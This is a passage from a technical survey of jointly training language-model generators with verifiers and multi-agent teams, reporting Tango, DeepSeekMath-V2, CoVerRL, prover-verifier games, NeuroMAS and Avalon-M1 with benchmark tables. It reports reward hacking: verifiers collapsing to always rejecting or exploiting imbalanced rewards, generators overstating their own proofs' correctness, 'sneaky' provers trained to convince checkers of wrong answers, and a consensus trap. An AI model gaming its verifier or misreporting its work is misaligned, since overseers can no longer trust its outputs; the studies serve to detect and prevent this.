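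One printed example shows the weakness of this reward. The problem is to count the integers $n$ for which a certain expression is real, and the generator answers 1,000. The verifier correctly rejects this, but its explanation excludes $n=1$, where the expression equals zero and so is real. It also leaves out $n=100$ and counts 899 integers instead of 901. Its verdict still earns the full reward for correctness.

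These are the generator's scores, in percent:

| Training | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| GRPO | 74.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| GRPO with Tango | 81.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 65.0 | 43.9 | 46.1 |

The doubled score on AIME 2025 means six correct answers instead of three. The gains on MATH 500 and OlympiadBench are better evidence. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar average gains. The generator answers alone at test time, so its advantage doesn't come from extra model calls.

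However, training takes more computation. The researchers report that Tango needs 60 generator updates to match 200 updates of plain GRPO, which they call a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. But Tango also needs 40 warm-up updates beforehand and 20 verifier updates during those 60, for a total of 120, and the verifier has to review every solution.

The verifier improved too. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the faulty step in a solution, it scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. A mathematics model with 72 billion parameters averaged 45.5 but did worse than Tango's verifier on the two hardest parts.

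The researchers tested whether both roles need to learn by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on a toy task, joining the last letters of several words. When the generator was frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. A generator trained with a frozen verifier made no progress for the first 20 updates and finished below plain GRPO, which used no verifier. But the frozen verifier had received only brief training, so the second result mainly shows that inaccurate comments do harm. It doesn't show how a good verifier would perform if it stopped learning halfway through.

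### The verifier that always approves

If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that approves everything has an accuracy of 90% and provides no information. Compare it with a verifier that approves 90% of correct solutions and catches 60% of wrong ones:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correct among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Approves selectively | 87% | 75% | 95% |

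A reward for plain accuracy favours the useless verifier over the useful one. Using balanced accuracy, the average of the verifier's success rates on correct and on wrong solutions, reverses this.

When the generator is weak, the verifier's easy strategy is to reject everything. Early in training, Tango's verifier quickly collapsed into always answering "incorrect". To counter this, Tango weights each solution by one over the square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or wrong. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, each correct one counts three times as much as a wrong one. The wrong ones together still have three times the weight of the correct ones, compared with nine times without the correction.

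Another remedy is to train on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a verifier exploited its reward when about 75% of its training solutions were wrong, and balancing the data solved the problem. But balanced data distort the verifier's probabilities. If the verifier gives a solution a 50% chance of being right, but 90% of the generator's solutions are right, the best estimate is 90%. Balancing also becomes harder as the generator improves, because it makes fewer mistakes.

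### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof often has no final number to check, and even a correct number can follow from faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade whole proofs. They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0.

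The verifier lists the faults it finds in a proof and predicts the proof's score. If it follows the format, it earns $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the score the experts gave. As in Tango, this reward doesn't depend on the reasons for the verdict, so a verifier could invent faults in a bad proof and still be rewarded for giving it the right score.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on the verifier's reviews, which mathematicians had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier could lose its reward for inventing a fault even if its score was right. The average rating of its reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, those ratings came from the meta-verifier,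 and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

The generator's training deals with another problem. When asked to prove a theorem and assess the proof in one response, it tended to call its work correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues rewarded it for both the proof and the assessment:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score for it, and $m$ is the meta-verification rating of the self-assessment. A badly formatted response earns nothing. With $m=1$, the rewards include:

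| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the verifier detects a flaw in a proof, the generator always gets a higher reward for admitting the flaw than for denying it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. If the verifier mistakenly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, the generator gets the highest reward by agreeing with that score.

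#### Keeping the verifier ahead

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade. For the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with many verifier calls. The system reviews each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every reported fault by majority vote. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no review finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The system discards unclear cases or passes them to experts.

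If each review has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error, eight independent reviews have an 83% chance of finding it. But reviews by one model aren't independent, and repeating them doesn't help with an error the model can't recognise. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

One model ends up doing both jobs. In each round, the generator starts from the newly trained verifier. From the second round onward, the verifier starts from a model fine-tuned on selected outputs of both kinds from the previous round.

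The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verdicts.

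These results depend on a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 reviews. The experiments also did not compare the procedure with one that used a frozen verifier, so they show that the whole procedure works but not how much co-training contributed.

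### When both roles agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the generator earns a reward when the verifier approves, and the verifier earns one when it agrees with the generator. If the generator answers 7 to every question and the verifier always approves, both get the maximum reward. More training won't correct this, because neither can increase its reward by changing its outputs.

Majority voting can cause a similar failure when it replaces the known answer. Suppose the most common answer is wrong, and 10 of 32 samples give it. Those 10 get an undeserved reward, but any other wrong answers rightly get nothing. As training makes the samples more alike, perhaps 30 of the 32 will give that wrong answer and earn the reward. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. In their experiment with a small Qwen3 model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%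 under this kind of training.

The method adds a verifier that shares the generator's weights. The verifier trains on equal numbers of solutions with the most common answer, which it learns to approve, and solutions with the rarest answer, which it learns to reject. If it rejects most of the solutions it checks that have the most common answer, training skips the question. This can work without known answers because the most common answer is right on most questions, so the verifier can learn what good reasoning looks like and apply that to questions where the most common answer is wrong.

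By the end, the verifier filtered out nearly half of the wrong cases, up from 22%, and discarded about 5% of the correct ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, the three models' first answers scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with majority voting alone. Pan and colleagues also tested a frozen verifier, this time on real mathematics. Accuracy on MATH 500 after the model had a chance to revise fell from 71.9% to 64.6%, and revising no longer helped.

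The remaining half of the wrong cases still produced false rewards, and no amount of data from the same verifier can reveal them. Moya and colleagues prove this for a fixed verifier by comparing a situation where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same records. Distinguishing the two situations requires outside information, such as an audit of some accepted answers.

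Tango gets this information from known answers, and DeepSeekMath-V2 initially got it from experts. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a formal proof checker. It takes the most common answer among the samples and rewards it as correct only if formal verification succeeds. If the check is inconclusive, JURY-RL lowers the reward for that answer.

### Learning to generate by learning to verify

A verifier's training can also make the same model a better generator. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own answers. Both kinds of training used known answers and ran for 1,000 steps, and the verification batches contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The researchers then had every model solve problems from six benchmarks:

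| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained to verify were about as accurate and wrote much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models recognise when a solution needs checking and write fewer empty checks. Another possible reason is that judging an answer often requires solving the problem, so verification training also gives practice at solving.

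Matching the models trained to solve problems may not be a demanding standard. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answers were chosen by voting, training it to solve problems raised its score on MATH 500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%, while training it to verify raised the score to 55.2%.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the benefit runs only from verifying to solving, because learning to solve doesn't teach a model to verify. Results from their smaller models support this. The 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly judged 46% of another model's solutions both before and after it learned to solve, and 62% after it learned to verify. But for the largest model, training to solve raised this figure by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to verify.

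Alternating between solving and verifying gave a higher average accuracy than training only to solve at all three model sizes (22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%), although the middle model did just as well when trained only to verify. Combining the two tasks in every update gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%, which for the largest model was worse than training only to solve.

### Can people still check the solutions?

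A trained verifier can accept a solution that people find hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained an OpenAI model on school arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

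The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller verifier. They instructed the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", rewarding the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and the sneaky role for convincing it of wrong ones. In every round, they trained a new verifier on balanced samples from the current and earlier provers, then trained a new prover against it. The sneaky role thus kept supplying convincing errors even as the helpful role made fewer mistakes.

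As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often. People found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

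The size of the verifier mattered. Provers trained against a verifier as large as themselves performed well but wrote solutions that were hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, but they couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy, a drop the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kim and Lee avoid this drop by training one model to solve the problem and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check.

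In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% with the translator, while a single prover trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had done scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover's score may be low partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, but training penalises the translator for making a wrong answer unusually convincing. Kim and Lee noticed that the translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

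## Whether joint training beats training one model alone

Joint training usually improves a team's performance. Some trained teams also beat single models. MALT beat an untrained model and Dr. MAS beat a trained one, but in both cases the team could generate more text per answer than the single model. A trained team differs from an ordinary model in three ways: it has been trained on the task, it uses more computation per answer, and it divides the work into roles. To learn whether the roles help, researchers have to hold training and computation constant.

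### Controls for training, computation and structure

A fair test compares the team with a single model that has had the same training and gets as many samples or tokens as the team. A stricter test also uses that single model in every role of the workflow, so the only difference is whether training took place inside the workflow.

The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. In the voting workflow of Zeng and colleagues, where an aggregator draws on three generators' answers, the jointly trained 1.7-billion-parameter team with separate weights scored 50.9% on mathematics. Here is how that compares with each control:

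| Control | Control's score (%) | Trained team's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles, untrained | 31.2 | +19.7 |
| Single-agent RL, one response | 49.9 | +1.0 |
| Single-agent RL in every role | 50.2 | +0.7 |
| Single-agent RL, majority vote over three responses | 57.8 | −6.9 |

The majority vote uses about as many tokens as the trained team (10,000 per question) and needs no training in roles. It also does much better than the same model placed in every role, probably because a program counts the votes, whereas the model in the aggregator role was never trained to aggregate.

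Repeated sampling is a hard control for untrained teams to beat, too. In the data Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected, the team's margin over repeated sampling was smaller than its margin over a single answer in 279 of 318 comparisons.

Equal training is harder to arrange. Zeng and colleagues gave all systems the same training configuration and nominal number of steps, but the teams wrote more text per problem and so had more to learn from, which should favour them if anything.

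### Thirty-six trained teams

The main experiment trains 36 teams, covering every combination of three workflows, two tasks, three sizes of Qwen3 and two ways of assigning weights. In the evaluator loop, a generator answers and an evaluator either accepts the answer or returns it with a critique. The generator gets up to three attempts on mathematics and two on code. Voting works as described above. In the coordinator workflow, one role plans the work, three workers each attempt the problem, and a synthesizer combines their attempts into a single answer.

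The researchers trained every team with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem. Every role received the outcome reward, normalised separately for each role as in Dr. MAS. With separate weights, each type of role has its own LoRA adapter, so the three voters share one. The researchers tested on 1,412 mathematics problems and 1,000 coding problems and reported each system's best checkpoint within 300 steps. All scores are percentages.

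| Task and size | Workflow | Untrained | Trained, separate weights | Trained, shared weights | Single-agent RL, one response | Single-agent RL in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6B | Evaluator loop | 11.3 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| | Voting | 11.7 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| | Coordinator | 13.0 | 36.0 | 31.6 | 31.4 | 37.7 |
| Mathematics, 1.7B | Evaluator loop | 28.7 | 57.6 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 48.4 |
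| | Voting | 31.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 49.9 | 50.2 |
| | Coordinator | 32.1 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 49.9 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics, 4B | Evaluator loop | 48.2 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| | Voting | 53.0 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 71.0 |
| | Coordinator | 54.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 76.1 |
| Code, 0.6B | Evaluator loop | 6.5 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| | Voting | 6.9 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| | Coordinator | 6.7 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
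| Code, 1.7B | Evaluator loop | 12.0 | 22.7 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| | Voting | 12.7 | 18.9 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 19.5 |
| | Coordinator | 15.0 | 21.8 | 19.0 | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| Code, 4B | Evaluator loop | 25.5 | 30.3 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| | Voting | 26.6 | 32.2 | 29.7 | 33.3 | 35.8 |
| | Coordinator | 27.8 | 33.6 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |

All 36 teams improved on their untrained versions, by 3 to 29 points. The control was a team with a model trained alone with RL in every role. Only the evaluator loop with separate weights clearly beat this control, in every setting except code with the largest model. A few other teams scored up to about 2 points higher than the control, which the researchers treat as a tie.

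The exception on code may be partly due to a short run. The loop with separate weights stopped training at step 160, while the version with shared weights reached its best score at step 230. Over comparable periods, the difference between them was within noise.

### Why voting and coordination fell short

Zeng and colleagues split each team's improvement into the gain from the roles that solve problems and the gain from the rest of the workflow. Averaged over the sampled checkpoints on mathematics, voters' own answers were 9.7 points less accurate than those of single-agent RL, and workers' answers were 11.8 points less accurate. On code, the gaps were 1.6 and 3.5 points. A team can therefore beat single-agent RL only if the rest of the workflow adds enough accuracy to more than make up for this gap.

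The shared reward explains part of this loss, because it also credits wrong answers whenever the team succeeds. On mathematics, 25% of the voters' rewarded answers and 36% of the workers' were wrong. In a control run at 1.7 billion parameters, rewarding each voter for its own answer raised the team's best score from 50.9% to 56.0%, but a majority vote over the model trained alone still did slightly better.

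The aggregator learned little beyond majority voting, which a program could do. By the end of training, it scored within about half a point of a majority vote at the two smaller model sizes and 3.1 points above it at the largest. When one voter was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter aggregator chose the right answer in only 4 of 21 cases.

When the coordinator's synthesizer wrote only a final answer, it also returned the workers' most common answer in 536 of 538 cases at that size. But it sometimes wrote a longer solution of its own, and on 14% of all problems the team was right even though no worker was. By then, 64% of the workers' solutions hit the length limit, so part of the problem-solving had moved to the synthesizer.

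### What the evaluator loop learned

The evaluator learned to recognise unfinished answers, but not finished answers that were wrong. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator accepted all 49 unfinished attempts it saw. Late in training, it rejected 683 of 756 wrong first attempts that had hit the 5,120-token limit, but only 2 of the 99 that were finished and wrong.

The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be correct. At the 1.7-billion-parameter team's peak, 58% of first attempts were unfinished, but 89% of the finished ones were correct, compared with 71% for single-agent RL. If unfinished attempts count as failures, the generator's first-attempt accuracy was 38%, about 10 points below single-agent RL. The loop then reached correct answers on 293 of the 808 unfinished attempts, which raised the final accuracy to 59% in that evaluation.

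The division of labour was different in the smallest model, where the evaluator was often solving the problems itself. The team corrected 408 wrong first attempts, and in 344 of these cases the evaluator had stated the correct answer before the generator did.

The generator leaves most first attempts unfinished, so this strategy works only if the evaluator sends them back and the generator can then complete them. The loop's usefulness also depends on the length limit, so Zeng and colleagues tested simpler ways around it. The table gives accuracy on mathematics and the average number of tokens per problem, in thousands.

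| System | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained loop, separate weights | 39.5% (14.1) | 57.6% (7.5) | 75.2% (7.6) |
| Its generator with a fixed retry rule, no evaluator | 34.3% (11.2) | 60.4% (6.7) | 74.9% (7.1) |
| Single-agent RL, one response of up to 5,120 tokens | 31.4% (3.5) | 49.9% (3.3) | 66.6% (2.9) |
| Single-agent RL with the same retry rule | 33.3% (4.0) | 55.9% (4.1) | 73.3% (3.4) |
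| Single-agent RL, one response of up to 10,240 tokens | 33.8% (3.9) | 57.4% (4.0) | 74.6% (3.5) |
| Single-agent RL, one response of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6% (3.9) | 56.4% (4.1) | 76.3% (3.6) |
| Single-agent RL, majority vote over three responses | 36.9% (10.5) | 57.8% (10.0) | 74.0% (8.8) |

The fixed rule sends back every unfinished attempt and accepts everything else. Replacing the trained evaluator with this rule causes no measurable loss at the two larger sizes but lowers the score by 5 points at the smallest, as one would expect if the evaluator had been supplying answers.

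When both use the same retry rule, the generator from the 1.7-billion-parameter loop still beats the generator trained alone by 4.5 points, although it also makes more attempts (1.75 per problem, compared with 1.31). This is the best evidence in the study that joint training taught a role something that training alone did not. At the other two sizes, the difference is under 2 points and could be due to chance.

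Allowing longer responses is an even simpler substitute for the loop. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained alone could write up to 10,240 tokens, it scored 57.4%, almost the same as the loop, and used about half as many tokens. At 4 billion parameters, the single model with the highest limit scored 1.1 points more than the loop. Much of what the loop learned was therefore how to work around a length limit that developers can raise.

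The smallest model was the only one whose loop beat every control in the table. Choosing each system's best checkpoint on the test problems can inflate its score. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that the loop led its strongest control by 3.2 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for the middle one, but trailed it by 1.1 for the largest.

### Short texts dominate a shared gradient

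Teams with separate weights usually scored higher than teams with shared weights, and they learned faster. When roles share weights, how the loss is averaged determines how much each role contributes to the shared update. The training software averaged the loss over the tokens in each text, then over texts. In the voting team with 1.7 billion parameters, the aggregator's texts averaged 163 tokens and the voters' texts 2,241, so each aggregator token counted almost 14 times as much as a voter token.

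Averaging over a long text also cancels out much of the variation between its tokens. Suppose every token's gradient were equally large and pointed in an independent direction. The average over $n$ tokens would then have a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so one aggregator text would have a gradient $\sqrt{2241/163}\approx3.7$ times as large as one voter text. The gradients of three voters would add up to $\sqrt3$ times the size of one, so the aggregator's share of the total would be

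$$\frac{3.7}{3.7+\sqrt3}\approx0.68.$$

Zeng and colleagues measured the aggregator's share at 76% to 90%, although it writes only a quarter of the texts. In the evaluator loop at that size, the evaluator writes half the texts, and its share was 79% to 95%. On code, where the voting team's roles write texts of similar length, the aggregator's share was only 15% to 33%.

The aggregator's gradient is just as dominant when the roles have separate weights, but then it changes only the aggregator's adapter. With shared weights, it also largely determines the direction of the voters' update. In most comparisons, the shared adapter changed more per training step than any of the separate adapters, so small updates do not explain why it learned slowly.

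To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied each text's loss by its role's average length, so that the voters' longer texts counted for more. The shared voting team then reached 90% of its comparison gain at step 136 instead of step 281. The team with separate weights took 109 steps in its comparison with the original shared team. The reweighted team's best score (49.2%) was also close to that of the team with separate weights (50.9%). But reweighting closed only about half of the gap between the shared and separate voters' own accuracy, so uneven gradients don't explain the whole gap.

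This setting doesn't arise when one model trains alone on one kind of text. Zhang notes a similar problem with MATPO, a 2025 system that trains one model as both planner and worker. MATPO's reported improvement over a single-agent baseline is 18.38%, but its training needs careful balancing so that neither role dominates.

### Repeated roles drift after their peak

The teams with separate weights had a different problem, with some scoring lower on mathematics as training went on. The 1.7-billion-parameter voting team fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300. With 4 billion parameters, the voting team fell from 68.1% to 54.9% and the coordinator workflow from 67.9% to 60.0%.

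The decline came from the voters and workers, the roles that several instances play at once. Each training step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each, so the aggregator generated 512 texts per step and the three voters together generated 1,536. The software updated an adapter once for every 512 texts, so each step updated the voters' adapter three times and the aggregator's once.

As the 1.7-billion-parameter team got worse, the voters' entropy (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) rose to 12 times its early level. Their adapter also changed in a more consistent direction than random noise would explain. The team's success on its training problems also fell, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting, where training scores stay high while test scores fall.

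Zeng and colleagues then changed parts of this voting run to see which were necessary for the decline. The last column gives the change in accuracy from the peak to the final checkpoint.

| Run with the 1.7B model | Best score (step) | Later change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, separate weights | 50.9% (190) | −10.2 |
| Each voter rewarded for its own answer | 56.0% (190) | −8.3 |
| Generator alone, still with three updates per step | 50.2% (170) | −7.4 |
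| One update per step for all three voters | 60.9% (470) | −2.0 |
| Voting, shared weights | 48.6% (400) | −0.9 |
| Shared weights, loss reweighted by length | 49.2% (190) | −14.5 |
| Single-agent RL | 53.9% (390) | −0.5 |

A generator with no team also declined, so the drift requires neither the shared reward nor interaction between roles. Merging the voters' three updates into one delayed the decline past the end of the run. But frequent updates can't be the whole cause, because the shared adapter received four per step and declined only after the researchers gave the voters more weight in its gradient. The evaluator loop with 1.7 billion parameters also declined late in training, although it has no repeated role.

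The best score of the run with merged updates was 7 points above single-agent RL's, even when the single model also trained for longer, so voting's poor results in the main experiment may partly reflect an update schedule that suited it badly. The fair comparison would be a majority vote over the longer-trained single model, but the only single-model vote, at 57.8%, was taken at step 290.

The released software for Dr. MAS gives each model a fixed number of updates per step, while in the software for AT-GRPO the number grows with the amount of text. Neither paper tested a team with several parallel instances of one role.

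Each of the 36 teams was trained only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. The models all come from one family and have at most 4 billion parameters. Training updated small adapters rather than all the models' weights, and used only one mathematics dataset and one coding dataset. None of the models used tools or worked on long tasks, where dividing the work might matter more.

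### When dividing a task could save data

Theory might indicate which tasks suit a team. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) analyses how many samples a single model or a team needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward its design allows. It divides the output into $K$ consecutive segments, each written by an agent with its own parameters. The team's reward is the average of the segments' rewards. A segment's reward depends only on the question and that segment if the subtasks are independent, and also on the earlier segments if they are dependent.

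They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that parameters stay within a bounded region, that texts have a maximum length, and that a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in each token's probabilities. Let $d$ be the number of trainable parameters in the single model and $d_i$ the number in agent $i$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples that suffice are:

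$$\begin{aligned}
N_{\text{single}}&\sim\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\\
N_{\text{independent}}&\sim\frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}\\
N_{\text{dependent}}&\sim\frac{K^2\sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the single model has 12 million trainable parameters and each of three agents has 4 million. For independent subtasks, the team's bound is a third of the single model's, because all three agents learn from the same samples at once. For dependent subtasks, the team's bound is nine times the single model's, so to match it, the three agents could have only about 1.3 million parameters in total.

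Su and Wu attribute the factor $K^2$ to errors that spread from one agent to the next, but it may come from their method of proof. A team whose agents write in turn is itself a policy with $\sum_i d_i$ parameters and a reward between 0 and 1, so their single-model theorem applies to it and gives $\sum_i d_i/\varepsilon^2$, without the factor. These formulas are also upper limits on the data needed, so a higher limit for teams doesn't prove that teams need more data.

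They also ask what happens if developers treat dependent subtasks as independent. Let $\alpha$ be the largest possible difference between the true reward and the average of the separate ones. If the logarithmic terms are similar, the team keeps its advantage when

$$\frac{\max_i d_i}{d}\le\Big(1-\frac{2\alpha}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

In the example, the left side is 1/3, so $\alpha$ can be at most $0.21\,\varepsilon$. Coming within 0.1 of the best reward therefore requires that the two rewards never differ by more than about 0.02. An outcome reward usually fails this test. If an answer counts only when all three parts are right, one wrong part gives a true reward of 0 but an average of 2/3.

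To test the theory, Su and Wu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. They created independent subtasks by joining several questions, and dependent ones by splitting a solution into thinking and solving. The team needed less data than the single model when the subtasks were independent and more when they were dependent, consistent with the theory.

The theory doesn't explain the results of Zeng and colleagues well. The evaluator loop did best even though its roles depend strongly on each other. The voters work independently but did poorly, since they all repeat the whole task instead of dividing it. Each role's adapter was also as large as the single model's, and the formulas don't predict a saving in data when that is so. The two studies also measure different things. Su and Wu count the data needed to approach the best result a design allows, while the loop gained largely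 from extra attempts, which raise that best result.

Another theoretical argument concerns the number of parameters rather than the amount of data. In *NeuroMAS*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that, with enough parameters, a team can make fewer errors than a single model of the same total size. They assume that the task splits into simpler parts and that small errors in the parts don't grow out of control. They also assume that a single model's error falls more slowly than the team's as parameters are added, which already assumes most of the conclusion. They acknowledge that the advantage may disappear if a single model learns the same division of the task internally.

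### NeuroMAS: a team without assigned roles

The same paper includes an experiment with more favourable results for teams. NeuroMAS arranges calls to a language model in layers, like a neural network whose connections carry text. Each node is given its position but no instruction to plan, solve or criticise. All nodes share one frozen model, and each has its own small adapter. The adapters are trained together with REINFORCE on the final reward.

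The three-node team has 6.9 million trainable parameters in total, and the single model in the comparison has the same number in one larger adapter. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-0.6B, in percent. The first row shows the best result on each test among seven methods without training.

| Method | ARC (science) | Navigate | Algebra | Physics | Medicine | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
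| Best untrained method | 46.0 | 44.5 | 35.0 | 25.5 | 43.5 | 24.4 |
| Single-agent RL | 46.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 17.7 |
| MALT | 53.5 | 43.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| NeuroMAS, three nodes | 56.5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

NeuroMAS beats single-agent RL on all six tests, and MALT does so on five. But the trained single model is a weak baseline, because it never does better than the best untrained method. It also makes one call per question, while the teams make three. The researchers matched the number of calls, by sampling the single model repeatedly, only on the algebra test, where NeuroMAS won with three, five and seven calls. They don't report testing a team with the trained single model in every node.

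In another test, using a model with 7 billion parameters, NeuroMAS scored 15.2% on problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition, and the best alternative scored 9.1%. These percentages would fit 5 and 3 correct answers out of 33, a difference too small to show that the advantage holds for larger models.

Adding nodes didn't reliably help. On the Navigate test, larger teams did worse when trained from scratch, but better when grown from a smaller trained team whose nodes kept their adapters.

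### Avalon-M1: a much larger model

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026) reports joint training with a 120-billion-parameter model. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, who work at the same time and communicate through a message board and shared files. All the agents use the same weights, and every token they write gets the same advantage. The model trained for 200 steps on 147 environments, including software projects, research and financial tasks.

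After training, an organisation with up to eight specialists beat a single agent with the same weights on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average over all 16. To account for computation, the researchers added two controls. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked independently, and the same model then read their work and chose an answer. Here are the results on six of the benchmarks, in percent:

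| Benchmark | Single agent | Organisation | Single agent, equal tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp (searching) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
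| Terminal-Bench (software) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, the single agent achieved about four fifths of the same gain when it was allowed to use as many tokens. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the organisation scored less than a point higher than the eight independent agents. Its advantage was clearest on professional work, which can be divided into parts. Independent attempts worked better for searching, where one of the eight may find the answer and the selector can recognise it. On the two software benchmarks in the table, the organisation did worse than an ordinary single agent.

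The organisation's main advantage was speed. Assuming fixed rates of reading and writing, the researchers estimate that it took about a third as long as the single agent with equal tokens and a little over half as long as the independent agents. A proof problem took it 48 minutes on average, compared with 132 for that single agent. Comparisons of accuracy at equal computation don't show this advantage.

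Training inside the organisation seems to have taught the model to use it. Zarov and colleagues ran the same software with Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's own post-trained version of the same base model. Nemotron scored 2.7 points lower on average as an organisation than as a single agent. Teams in the smaller experiments similarly learned to use their workflows, even when they didn't beat the best single-model control.

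However, all three single-agent scores come from a model that trained mostly in organisations, with only about a tenth of its training tokens coming from single-agent work. Zarov and colleagues lacked the compute to train another model alone on the same tasks with an equal budget, and such a model might have closed the remaining gaps. The experiment therefore compares ways of using a jointly trained model, rather than joint training with single-agent training.

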